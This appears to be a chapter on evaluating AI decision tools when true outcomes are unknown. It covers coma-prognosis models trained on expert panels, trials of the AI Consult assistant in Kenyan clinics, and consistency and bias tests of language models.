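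When doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient, nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered, just as nobody can learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) uses the term "label indeterminacy" for cases like this, where some correct labels are unknowable and every way of filling them in involves an arbitrary choice or an unverifiable assumption. The study covered 2,676 patients from one American medical centre. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 1,650 of them, so the true outcome was known for only 1,026.

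For most of the 1,650 patients, the researchers had specialists' estimates of what would have happened with continued treatment, which are very rare. Jonathan Elmer and colleagues had recruited 38 leading specialists from several countries. Over two years, groups of three or more met by video, heard a summary of each patient's case and asked questions. Each specialist then separately rated the chance of recovery on a seven-point scale from "no chance of awakening" to "more likely than not to awaken".

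Schoeffer and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in how they handled the patients with unknown outcomes. The table shows six of them. Doctors often use a 1 percent chance of recovery as the threshold for withdrawing treatment, so the last column gives the share of the 1,650 patients each model would put at or below that threshold.

| Treatment of the unknown outcomes | AUC on known outcomes | Forecast of 1% or less |
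|---|---|---|
| Assume that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52% |
| Use the panel only where all three experts saw a chance of 1% or less | 0.924 | 44% |
| Leave these patients out | 0.925 | 30% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient with a known outcome | 0.924 | 23% |
| Use the average of three experts | 0.927 | 7% |
| Use the most optimistic of three experts | 0.926 | 0.6% |

A hospital would find little difference between these models if it compared them on known outcomes. But for 323 of the 1,650 patients, or one in five, at least one of the ten models forecast a chance of 1 percent or less while another forecast more than 10 percent. The models also ranked the patients differently, so their disagreement wasn't only that some gave higher forecasts overall. For one patient, the model trained on the most optimistic opinions forecast a chance above 70 percent and the model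 that copied similar patients forecast less than 5 percent, while for another patient the two forecasts were reversed.

Some of the difference comes from how the researchers converted ratings to numbers. They used the top of each range, so "very small chance" (1 to 5 percent) became 5 percent. If two experts see no chance and the third sees a very small one, the average is 1.7 percent, which is over the threshold. The 7 percent in the table might have been much higher if they had used the middle or bottom of each range, and no data can show which conversion is correct.

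Schoeffer and colleagues recommend testing a model on cases with known outcomes, then comparing several versions of it on the rest. Developers should also disclose how they filled in the missing labels and what they had to assume. A hospital could ask for these results and disclosures before buying a tool, and could have the tool withhold its forecast when its versions disagree about a patient.

### Judging a model against the panel

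In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same panel's ratings both to train models and to evaluate them. Their data cover 1,068 patients with known outcomes and 1,429 without. Some patients in the second group died of another cause, such as organ failure, before anyone could see whether they would wake.

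For known outcomes, Shen and colleagues report AUC and the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for recovery, 0 otherwise). Lower Brier scores are better. For unknown outcomes, they report how far the model's forecast was from the experts' average.

| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from the experts, unknown outcomes |
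|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.88 | 0.12 | 41 points |
| Moderately adjusted towards the experts | 0.88 | 0.23 | 12 points |
| Strongly adjusted towards the experts | 0.88 | 0.41 | 5 points |

The adjusted models also gave extra weight to patients who were known not to have recovered. AUC hardly changed because it measures only ranking, but the predicted probabilities became much worse. In the group with known outcomes, 68 percent recovered, and forecasting 68 percent for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.22. The moderately adjusted model did slightly worse than that, and the strongly adjusted one did much worse.

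The model trained only on known outcomes has the opposite problem, giving high chances of recovery to patients whom the panel considered very unlikely to wake. Doctors had mostly continued treatment for patients who looked likely to recover, so the model learned from patients with unusually good prospects. The strongly adjusted model's estimates came close to the panel's partly because it gave almost everyone a low chance, including patients for whom all the experts saw some hope.

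Neither column of errors measures accuracy for patients whose outcomes are unknown. Shen and colleagues call the ratings imperfect evidence of what experts believe and leave the choice between the models to those who can weigh the clinical consequences of each kind of failure. A family deciding whether to continue treatment would need to know that a low forecast came mainly from the panel.

### When the whole panel is wrong

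Suppose every specialist wrongly believes that a certain result on a brain test rules out waking. Doctors withdraw life support whenever they see that result, so no patient with it ever wakes, and nobody discovers the mistake. A panel of specialists would then unanimously give all these patients "no chance".

None of the methods above would detect this mistake. Stutz and colleagues' model treats agreement as certainty because it relies on the same kind of independence assumption as the formulas for judges and juries. Separating agreed from disputed cases would put these patients in the agreed group, where the results look most trustworthy. If ten of 100 such patients would have woken, an AI that copied the panel would score 100 percent when measured against the panel's opinions, while an AI that correctly identified eight of the ten would score 92 percent.

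A larger panel would help only a little. Suppose each specialist's estimate is typically off by 10 points because of their own errors and by 5 points because of an error they all share. The average of three specialists would typically be off by √(5² + 10²/3), or 7.6 points. The average of all 38 would be off by 5.3 points, and no number of specialists could bring the error below 5.

The coma panel's members could have made the same errors for several reasons. They qualified through experience with these patients, recent publications and leading roles in major studies, so they probably knew the same research. Some of that research was based on patients whose treatment had ended early. The members rated each case separately, but only after hearing the same summary and one another's questions. They also knew that the patient's doctors had given up, which may have made recovery seem less likely.

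Doctors had withdrawn treatment from all of these patients, yet in many cases at least one specialist on the panel saw a substantial chance of recovery. This is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that the panel was not just repeating the original decisions. But a shared false belief would do the most damage in cases where no specialist was hopeful, and the ratings give no such reassurance about those cases.

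A hospital could test the panel by mixing in patients with known outcomes, without telling the specialists which ones they were. If patients whom every specialist rated hopeless had recovered, the hospital would see the error the specialists shared. The hospital would learn little from this test about the sickest patients, because doctors rarely continue their treatment. Records from hospitals that withdraw treatment later or less often could fill part of that gap, if their patients are otherwise similar.

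Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that the AI could report how specialists had judged similar patients and how much they disagreed, instead of predicting recovery. The panel's opinion would then be the right standard, since the AI's output would only describe that opinion. But doctors and families would still want to know whether the patient will wake, and might treat a report that every specialist was pessimistic as the answer.

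Hospitals could measure the tool's influence without a panel by withholding the AI's forecast at random, as the Dane County court did with its risk scores, and counting how many patients wake in each half. If 300 of every 1,000 patients wake without the forecast and 280 with it, the forecast has caused a net 20 additional deaths for every 1,000 patients among people who would have recovered, on the same assumptions as in the bail trial. By the rule of thumb used there, reliably detecting that difference would take about 8,400 patients in each half. The medical centre in Shen and colleagues' study had about 200 eligible patients a year and would need more than 80 years, so the trial would have to include many hospitals.

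## An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics: expert ratings against patient outcomes

A clinic can evaluate an AI tool by having physicians rate visits from the notes and by phoning patients a week later to ask about their illness. The tool may improve the ratings without any visible change in how patients recover, and the deployer then has to decide whether it is helping them. Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, faced this problem with AI Consult, an assistant built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o.

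Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice. Each time an officer finishes a part of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes to the model, which returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow shows a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still keep her original decision. In one visit, an officer prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a toddler with diarrhoea. She got a red warning that the tests had found no infection that called for the drug, and she removed the prescription.

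### The 2025 study

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits with and without AI Consult at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. After some clinicians left, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

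OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians read the notes, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan for each visit, and scored history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. The physicians did not know in which visits clinicians had used AI Consult, or that the study was about an AI tool.

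The main results cover the seven weeks from 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error counts here are estimates calculated from the published reductions.

| Errors per 1,000 visits | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Fall | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 278 | 190 | 88 | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Investigations | 349 | 313 | 36 | 10% (1 to 19) |
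| Diagnosis | 345 | 290 | 55 | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 568 | 496 | 72 | 13% (7 to 18) |

For treatment, the interval corresponds to roughly 39 to 104 fewer errors per 1,000 visits. Visits to the same clinician tend to resemble each other. When Korom and colleagues accounted for this, the reduction in investigation errors was no longer statistically significant, the reduction in history-taking errors shrank to 25 percent, and the other two reductions hardly changed.

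The physicians often disagreed with each other. Two of them rated 1,387 of the visits, and their chance-corrected agreement on whether there was an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For treatment, this means they agreed in about 61 percent of visits, compared with 50 percent by chance alone.

However, random disagreement can't explain the improvement, because unreliable ratings tend to make a real difference look smaller, as long as the physicians are equally unreliable about both groups. Suppose the true error rates are 50 percent without the tool and 40 percent with it, and that physicians spot 70 percent of real errors but also wrongly report one in 30 percent of visits without errors. They would report errors in 50 percent of visits without the tool and 46 percent with it, so a 10-point reduction would look like a 4-point reduction.

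### What patients reported

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit, and about 39 percent answered. Among those who answered, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinician had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The groups were also similar in how many patients saw a pharmacist, went to another clinic or made an unplanned return to Penda.

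The study was too small to reliably detect a fall from 4.3 to 3.8 percent. By the rule of thumb used for the bail trial, that would take about 26,000 patients per group, and only about 7,600 per group answered the phone.

Most of Penda's patients also recover whatever the clinician does. Physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI Consult, yet about 96 percent of the patients who answered were feeling better. If one treatment error in 20 keeps a patient ill for more than a week, preventing 72 errors per 1,000 visits would leave about four fewer patients per 1,000 still ill. A study would need about 50,000 patients per group to detect that difference.

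Some errors would never show up in such a call. The toddler's diarrhoea would probably have cleared up with or without metronidazole. Leaving the drug out spares the child side effects and gives bacteria less chance to become resistant. Patients may even prefer the wrong treatment. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9 percent of patients who received inappropriate medication sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3 percent of those who received only appropriate medication. A clinic that treated visits elsewhere as a sign of poor care could reward needless prescriptions.

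### Better notes or better care

The ratings could also have improved without any change in care. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. An officer who has always listened to patients' chests, and now writes it down because of a warning, will get a better score for the same examination. Hiding each visit's group from the raters doesn't prevent this, because the difference is in the notes. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where the score depends most on what the officer wrote.

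Some of the other results are harder to explain by documentation alone. For example, the physicians thought the main diagnosis was probably wrong in 23.2 percent of visits with the tool and 26.5 percent without it, although a fuller note can make the same diagnosis look better supported.

The physicians' ratings and the model's advice may also reflect the same international guidelines. If so, the physicians will favor an officer who follows the advice even where it doesn't suit patients in Nairobi. Several officers asked Penda to adapt the tool more closely to Kenyan guidelines and the drugs available locally. One complained of red warnings for giving injections to patients who were vomiting too much to keep tablets down.

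This bias could be larger when the raters are AI models. Korom and colleagues gave two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the same rating task as the physicians. The models found reductions in treatment errors of 21.5 and 19.1 percent, compared with the physicians' 12.7 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have found larger reductions because a language model had already checked the notes. Both models agreed with the physicians at least as well as the physicians agreed with each other, so a clinic that tested its AI raters only by their agreement with people would not have noticed any bias.

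A larger trial would increase statistical power, but it could not show whether better ratings reflect better care. To test that, a second clinician could examine the same patients without knowing which plans officers had made with the AI. Clinics could also send actors with rehearsed symptoms to officers in both groups and record what the officers asked, examined and prescribed. Laboratory tests can check some diagnoses without relying on opinions about good practice.

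### Physicians who saw the patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a second examination and laboratory tests to evaluate a similar assistant at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient. According to the analysis plan on the AEA RCT Registry, the original and revised plans were labelled A and B in random order. University physicians later reviewed some of the notes without seeing the patients.

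The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, and the university physicians preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, according to results on the AEA RCT Registry. Laboratory tests didn't show a clear benefit either. With the AI's feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They did not detect significantly more cases of these conditions.

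Mild illness can't explain this gap, because both groups of physicians judged plans rather than recoveries. The result suggests that reading notes alone can make an AI's help look more valuable than it is. The physicians at the clinics could still be wrong, for example if they share local habits that the AI was right to correct. The study also covered only two clinics in another country, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement at Penda was real.

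### The follow-up trial in Kenya

Penda's clinics then took part in a trial with much better follow-up, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. They phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days and lost touch with only about 1 percent. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, unplanned emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Physicians who did not know which group a patient was in decided which events counted.

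Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients with AI Consult and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool (95 percent interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher). The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients with AI Consult and 9 percent of the others. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

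Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They report that studying rare events such as hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Even two weeks may be too short for some benefits to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect. If she had missed it, the child might still have seemed well when the researchers called.

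Spillover, a concern in the bail trial too, may also have hidden some of the benefit. Some of the officers working without the tool had probably already learned from it, because the trial began four days after the first study ended and Penda had offered its staff an earlier version of AI Consult in 2024.

The ratings improved again. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes were about 70 percent higher with AI Consult. OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical help but had no role in the design or analysis, so its choice of raters is unlikely to explain the improvement in the first study. But when the researchers checked specific decisions, they found no clear gain. Officers used antibiotics correctly for 42 percent of feverish patients with AI Consult and 46 percent without it.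 That comparison included only 315 patients, so a substantial difference in either direction remains possible.

NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) bases its headline on the ratings. The ratings are some evidence of better decisions, but the physicians who gave them relied on notes that the AI had helped to write.

### Warnings left unresolved

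Penda could monitor how officers responded to the warnings without collecting ratings or phoning patients. Its main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which AI Consult's last response in at least one category was red. In the 2025 study, the software also ran in "shadow mode" for officers without AI Consult, recording the warnings it would have shown, so Penda could compare officers with and without the tool every week.

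| Share of visits, 2025 study | With AI Consult, start | With AI Consult, end | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response red in some category | 45% | 35% | 45–50% throughout |
| Last response red in some category | 35–40% | 20% | about 40% at the end |

At first, the officers who saw the warnings left almost as many unresolved as those who did not. Penda found that advice often arrived after the officer had moved on, so it cut the software's average response time to under three seconds. It also began coaching officers and showing them how their own rates compared with their colleagues'. The left-in-red rate then fell by about half. The reduction in treatment errors was 4 percent in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13 percent afterwards. The timing suggests that the changes helped, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the coaching and how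 much from the faster software.

Treatment errors were more common when the assistant's final response was more severe. Physicians found them in 68 percent of visits that ended with a red response for treatment, 54 percent of those that ended with yellow and 34 percent of those that ended with green. For investigations, the error rate was about 30 percent whatever the final colour.

A lower left-in-red rate shows only that more notes meet the model's criteria. An officer can sometimes clear a warning by adding a sentence, and she has a reason to do so if her manager compares her rate with her colleagues'. By the end of the study, the most compliant tenth of officers left almost nothing in red. Some of them may have been following bad advice, since the physicians in the 2026 trial judged about 4 percent of 1,000 red warnings unsafe or inappropriate. The fall in red first responses is just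 as ambiguous, because officers may have learned better medicine or only how to write notes that avoid red warnings. Penda could find out which by switching the tool off for some experienced users and having a second clinician examine their patients.

Shadow mode also made it possible to review individual cases. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing an officer who did not have AI Consult. The records contained several red warnings from the software, which might have saved the patient if the officer had seen them. But about 40 percent of visits in that group ended with a red warning, so finding one before a death is weak evidence that the tool can predict serious harm.

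### Harmful advice that reached the final notes

The first version of AI Consult gave advice only when an officer clicked a button, and the software stored the notes from before and after. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits from 2024 for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). In 62 percent of the visits, the officer made no changes in response to the advice. In 118 visits, the advice reduced a risk in the original notes. In 115, it included a potentially harmful recommendation, and in 67 of those the officer adopted at least part of it.

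Because the physicians had both versions of each decision, they could count improvements and harms separately instead of only the net effect. The counts still depend on the physicians' opinions, and officers may write a less careful first draft when they know advice is coming. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

Penda's own quality team had earlier checked 100 randomly chosen responses from the same version. It could assess 99 of them and found none unsafe. If 7.8 percent of responses contained harmful advice, as the larger review found, the chance of finding none in a sample of 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. If only the 2.5 percent with major safety concerns counted as harmful, the chance would be about 8 percent. The two teams may therefore have differed mainly over whether a minor risk counts as harm.

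## Altered cases: testing whether an AI contradicts itself

Suppose an AI advises a court to deny bail to a man with two earlier convictions and to grant it to an otherwise identical man with three. Even if nobody knows the right decision for either man, the AI has made at least one mistake. If the first man should get bail, the AI was wrong to advise denying it. If he should not, then the second man, whose record is worse, should not get it either, and the AI was wrong to advise granting it.

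Testers can look for contradictions like this one with an altered-case test. They change one detail of a case, give both versions to the AI and check whether the two answers could both be correct. This tests only the AI, whereas the withheld-advice test in Dane County examined a judge's decisions. It requires no outcomes or expert panel, so a deployer can run it before anyone uses the system.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the rule formally. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on be cases, and let *f*(*x*) be the AI's answer to case *x*. *P* is a relation between the cases that a person can verify, and *Q* is a relation that must then hold between the correct answers. The AI is consistent if, for all cases,

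*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⟹ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …)

In the bail example, *P* is "the two men are the same except that the second has a worse record", and *Q* is "the second man gets bail only if the first does". One pair of cases that satisfies *P* but breaks *Q* proves an error.

Contradictions also set a minimum for the error rate. Suppose a benefits office rewords 100 applications without changing any facts, and the AI gives opposite yes-or-no answers to the two wordings in 12 of them. Exactly one answer in each of those 12 pairs is wrong. In the other 88 pairs, both answers could be right or both could be wrong, so between 12 and 188 of the 200 answers are errors, or 6 to 94 percent. Finding few contradictions therefore doesn't show that an AI makes few mistakes.

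### Four kinds of rule

Fluri and colleagues used four rules to test forecasts by language models.

| Rule | Example | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Will Cavendish bananas fall below half of world banana exports by 2035? The same question in other words. | The probabilities are equal |
| Negation | Will more than half of US senators be women in 2035? Will half or fewer be women? | The probabilities add up to 1 |
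| Ordering | What will the men's 100-metre record be in 2028? In 2032? | The later record is not slower |
| Bayes' rule | How likely is *A*? How likely is *B*? How likely is each if the other happens? | *P*(*A* given *B*) × *P*(*B*) = *P*(*B* given *A*) × *P*(*A*) |

Both sides of the last equation are the probability that *A* and *B* both happen. Suppose an AI forecasts a 40 percent chance of a recession and a 50 percent chance that the government loses the next election. It also forecasts a 70 percent chance of a loss if there is a recession, and a 40 percent chance of a recession if the government loses. The chance of both events is then 28 percent calculated one way (0.4 × 0.7) and 20 percent calculated the other (0.5 × 0.4), so at least one of the four forecasts must be wrong.

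### The 2023 experiments

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, generated at random, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20 percent and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent, or about 180 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended a move. After Black made that move, it put the chance at zero.

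Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering still produced between a seventh and a third as many failures. A program that evolved test positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

The researchers then tested two language models from OpenAI on questions about future events. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if its score exceeded 0.2.

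| Rule | Tests | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Ordering | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 except on Bayes' rule, which Fluri and colleagues take as a sign that complex checks may keep revealing errors as models improve. But the rows are not directly comparable. For negation, a violation is strong if the sum of the two probabilities differs from 1 by more than 20 percentage points. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 4 points gives a score above 0.2 and counts as strong. The 8-point difference in the recession example would score 0.28.

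In the third experiment, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, based on a short description of each. The researchers made ten altered versions of each suspect's record, some better and some worse. For 78 suspects, or 5 percent, GPT-3.5 denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The rate was probably low because the descriptions contained so few facts that the model could apply a simple rule, which can be consistent but legally unsound.

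Another legal test shows that the result can depend on which fact researchers alter. An older language model predicted whether a government had violated someone's human rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the prediction in only a few borderline cases, but rewording the fact the model gave the most weight changed half of its "no violation" predictions.

### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tested later models on 350 logic questions, each with four reformulations. The questions have known answers, so the researchers could compare consistency with accuracy. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9 percent of the original questions correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would have rated them as equal. But GPT-5.4 got all five versions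 right for 86.6 percent of the questions, and GPT-5.4-mini for only 60.3 percent.

The difficulty of getting five answers right instead of one explains only part of the gap. If a model were 98.9 percent accurate on every version and its errors were independent, it would get all five right 95 percent of the time. Both models rarely failed when the reformulation only changed a sentence to the passive voice. They failed more often on double negatives and on contrapositives, which replace "if it rains, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

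Recent models also contradict themselves when forecasting. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events the next day. They then calculated how much a bettor could win for certain by betting at those probabilities. In one example, a model gave 40 percent to a small fall, 38.33 percent to a small rise, and 81.67 percent to "a small fall or a small rise", which should have been 78.33 percent, the sum of the first two. A bettor could use this gap to win 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock did.

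The average guaranteed win was 0.2 cents per dollar against the most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents against the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. Even GPT-OSS-120B became much less consistent when the question came with an irrelevant note. Remarks about the user's phone battery being at 70 percent and about having had coffee both had a measurable effect. But when the researchers put all 14 questions into one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared. A deployer should ask related questions in separate sessions, as its staff would, because asking them together may hide the problem.

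Contradictory answers sometimes also reveal the direction of the error. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability instead of text, on 160 items. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. Jev assessed each label in a separate question, and its three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. That is 38 percent per label instead of 33.3 percent, so Jev overestimated the probability that a label applied by about 5 percentage points on average. Establishing this did not require knowing any of the correct labels.

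### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

An AI could give consistent answers that are all wrong, so how useful these tests are as a signal depends on whether consistent systems tend to be more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared results on ten kinds of consistency check with Brier scores for a range of language model forecasters, using questions whose outcomes were already known. The table shows some of the correlations. A positive figure means that forecasters with more contradictions also tended to make worse forecasts.

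| Predictor of forecasting error | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of a conditional probability rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Violations of the rewording rule | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Violations of the negation rule | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Violations of all ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on college-level exam questions | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional probability rule, which resembles Bayes' rule, predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. The negation rule is easier to test, but its correlation with accuracy was positive on one set and negative on the other. The combined score predicted accuracy only slightly better than a general exam did, although a second way of scoring violations raised its correlations with accuracy to 0.85 and 0.66. The study tested few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models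 may simply be both more accurate and more consistent.

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship. They ranked their 15 models by consistency and by accuracy, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Memorization may have inflated this figure, because the training data for several models extended past the dates in the test. A model that had memorized what a stock did would be both accurate and consistent as a result.

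These comparisons can help a deployer choose a system, but a deployer that already has one needs to know which of its answers to doubt. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, asked each question 30 times as written and 30 times with a neutral sentence in front of it. A subtraction problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for example, might begin with a sentence about tourists at a castle. The researchers used how much the answers shifted to predict which ones were wrong. Averaged over 16 models, the AUC was 0.92 for school arithmetic but only 0.60 for high-school statistics. Repeating the original question without the added sentence gave 0.86 and 0.58.

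Checking stability is therefore useful for detecting failures in some tasks and nearly worthless in others, and a deployer without ground truth can't tell in advance which kind of task it has. It could test this on the few cases whose answers it knows, if those resemble the rest.

### Emergency patients with different backgrounds

Hospitals can use altered cases to test whether an AI treats patients differently because of their background. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's social description but kept the clinical details identical. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations, including how urgently to treat the patient and which tests to order.

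The recommendations sometimes changed with the patient's background. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a 2025 announcement by Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where Omar's team worked, reports that the models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. A later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, reports that the models more often directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients.

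If the difference in scans has no medical reason, some of the recommendations are wrong, but the test doesn't show which. The models may have recommended too many scans for rich patients, too few for poor ones, or both. To correct the problem, a hospital would need evidence about who benefits from a scan. No doctors acted on the advice in the experiment, but Omar's team planned to measure real-world effects by piloting models in hospitals.

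Some tests find no difference. In February 2026, Mount Sinai researchers published a safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI product that gives health advice to the public. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls it the first independent safety evaluation of the product. The researchers found that a patient's race or gender had no statistically detectable effect on how urgently ChatGPT Health advised people to seek care. But TechBriefly's *chatgpt health fails to triage 52 of true emergencies* (2026) notes that the confidence intervals were wide enough to include differences that would matter to patients.

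### Details that should change the answer

A worse criminal record can't be a reason to grant bail, but the rules for medical cases are less certain, although some details are clearly relevant. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) includes a question about the first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The dose is the patient's weight multiplied by 60 millilitres per kilogram and 0.5 units per millilitre, so a 50 kg patient gets 1,500 units and a 100 kg patient gets 3,000. An AI that gave both patients the same dose would be consistent but wrong. Deployers should therefore also include some altered cases in which the answer has to change.

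A patient's sex matters in some cases, such as abdominal pain, where a young woman may need a pregnancy test, but not in others, such as a broken wrist, which needs the same x-ray in a man or a woman. For another question from *Beyond Accuracy*, a language model had to propose a small clinical change that would alter the answer, and it changed the patient from a 24-year-old man to a woman. An automated judge gave this change full marks for plausibility, but *Beyond Accuracy* classed it as invalid. A change can be realistic without justifying a different answer, so a deployer shouldn't leave an automated judge to decide whether the answer should change.

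Social details are even harder to judge, because the same detail can justify changing one recommendation but not another. A doctor might reasonably prescribe a cheaper drug to a patient who can't afford the usual one, or keep a homeless patient in hospital overnight because he has nowhere to recover. But neither poverty nor homelessness makes a CT scan less useful for finding a bleed in the brain. According to the review, clinical reasoning and guidelines did not support the differences that Omar and colleagues found.

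Clinicians should write down before the test which recommendations may change and in which direction. If they wait until they see the results, they can probably think of a reason for almost any difference. Testers should also change as little as possible. A description such as "a Black woman on Medicaid" changes race, sex and insurance at once, so nobody can tell which one caused a different answer. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) signals identity only through the patient's name, and uses two names for each group to separate the effect of the group from that of a particular name.

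### Asking the identical question again

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so an answer that changes when a case is altered might have changed anyway. The pain management study cites measurements by Song and colleagues, who ran a clinical AI agent twice on identical prompts. Its decisions differed in 8.7 percent of the pairs overall, with rates ranging from 2.2 percent (moving a patient to intensive care) to 17.9 percent (being cautious with controlled drugs such as opioids). Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. If an audit compared one answer per version of each case and found that 15 percent of opioid decisions changed with the patient's race, those changes might all be random variation.

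Suppose an AI recommends an opioid in 90 percent of runs of one case. Two runs will give different answers 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even if the case is word-for-word the same. Suppose also that changing the patient's race lowers the recommendation rate to 80 percent. A run of the original case and a run of the altered one will then give different answers 26 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). That is only 8 points more than for two runs of the original, although the recommendation rate has fallen by 10 points.

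It is better to run each version many times and compare how often each leads to an opioid. Random variation shifts answers in both directions, so it tends to cancel out in this comparison. By the rule of thumb used for the bail trial, reliably detecting a fall from 90 to 80 percent would take about 200 runs of each version. This should cost little, since Li and colleagues paid less than eight cents for 3,360 answers from Jev.

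For the same reason, random variation is unlikely to explain the emergency department results. It would have had to favour high-income patients consistently across 1,000 cases and nine models.

Small tests are much easier to misread. *Instability Floors* (2026) reports a pilot with four written cases, in which describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions. Rerunning the original description changed 5 of 24. Without the rerun, the first result would have looked like evidence of bias, but the comparison doesn't rule out bias. At the rate of random change estimated from more repeats, six changes would have had a probability of 2 percent or less. Four cases are too few to settle the matter. Even if the AI had changed its answer in all four, the changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

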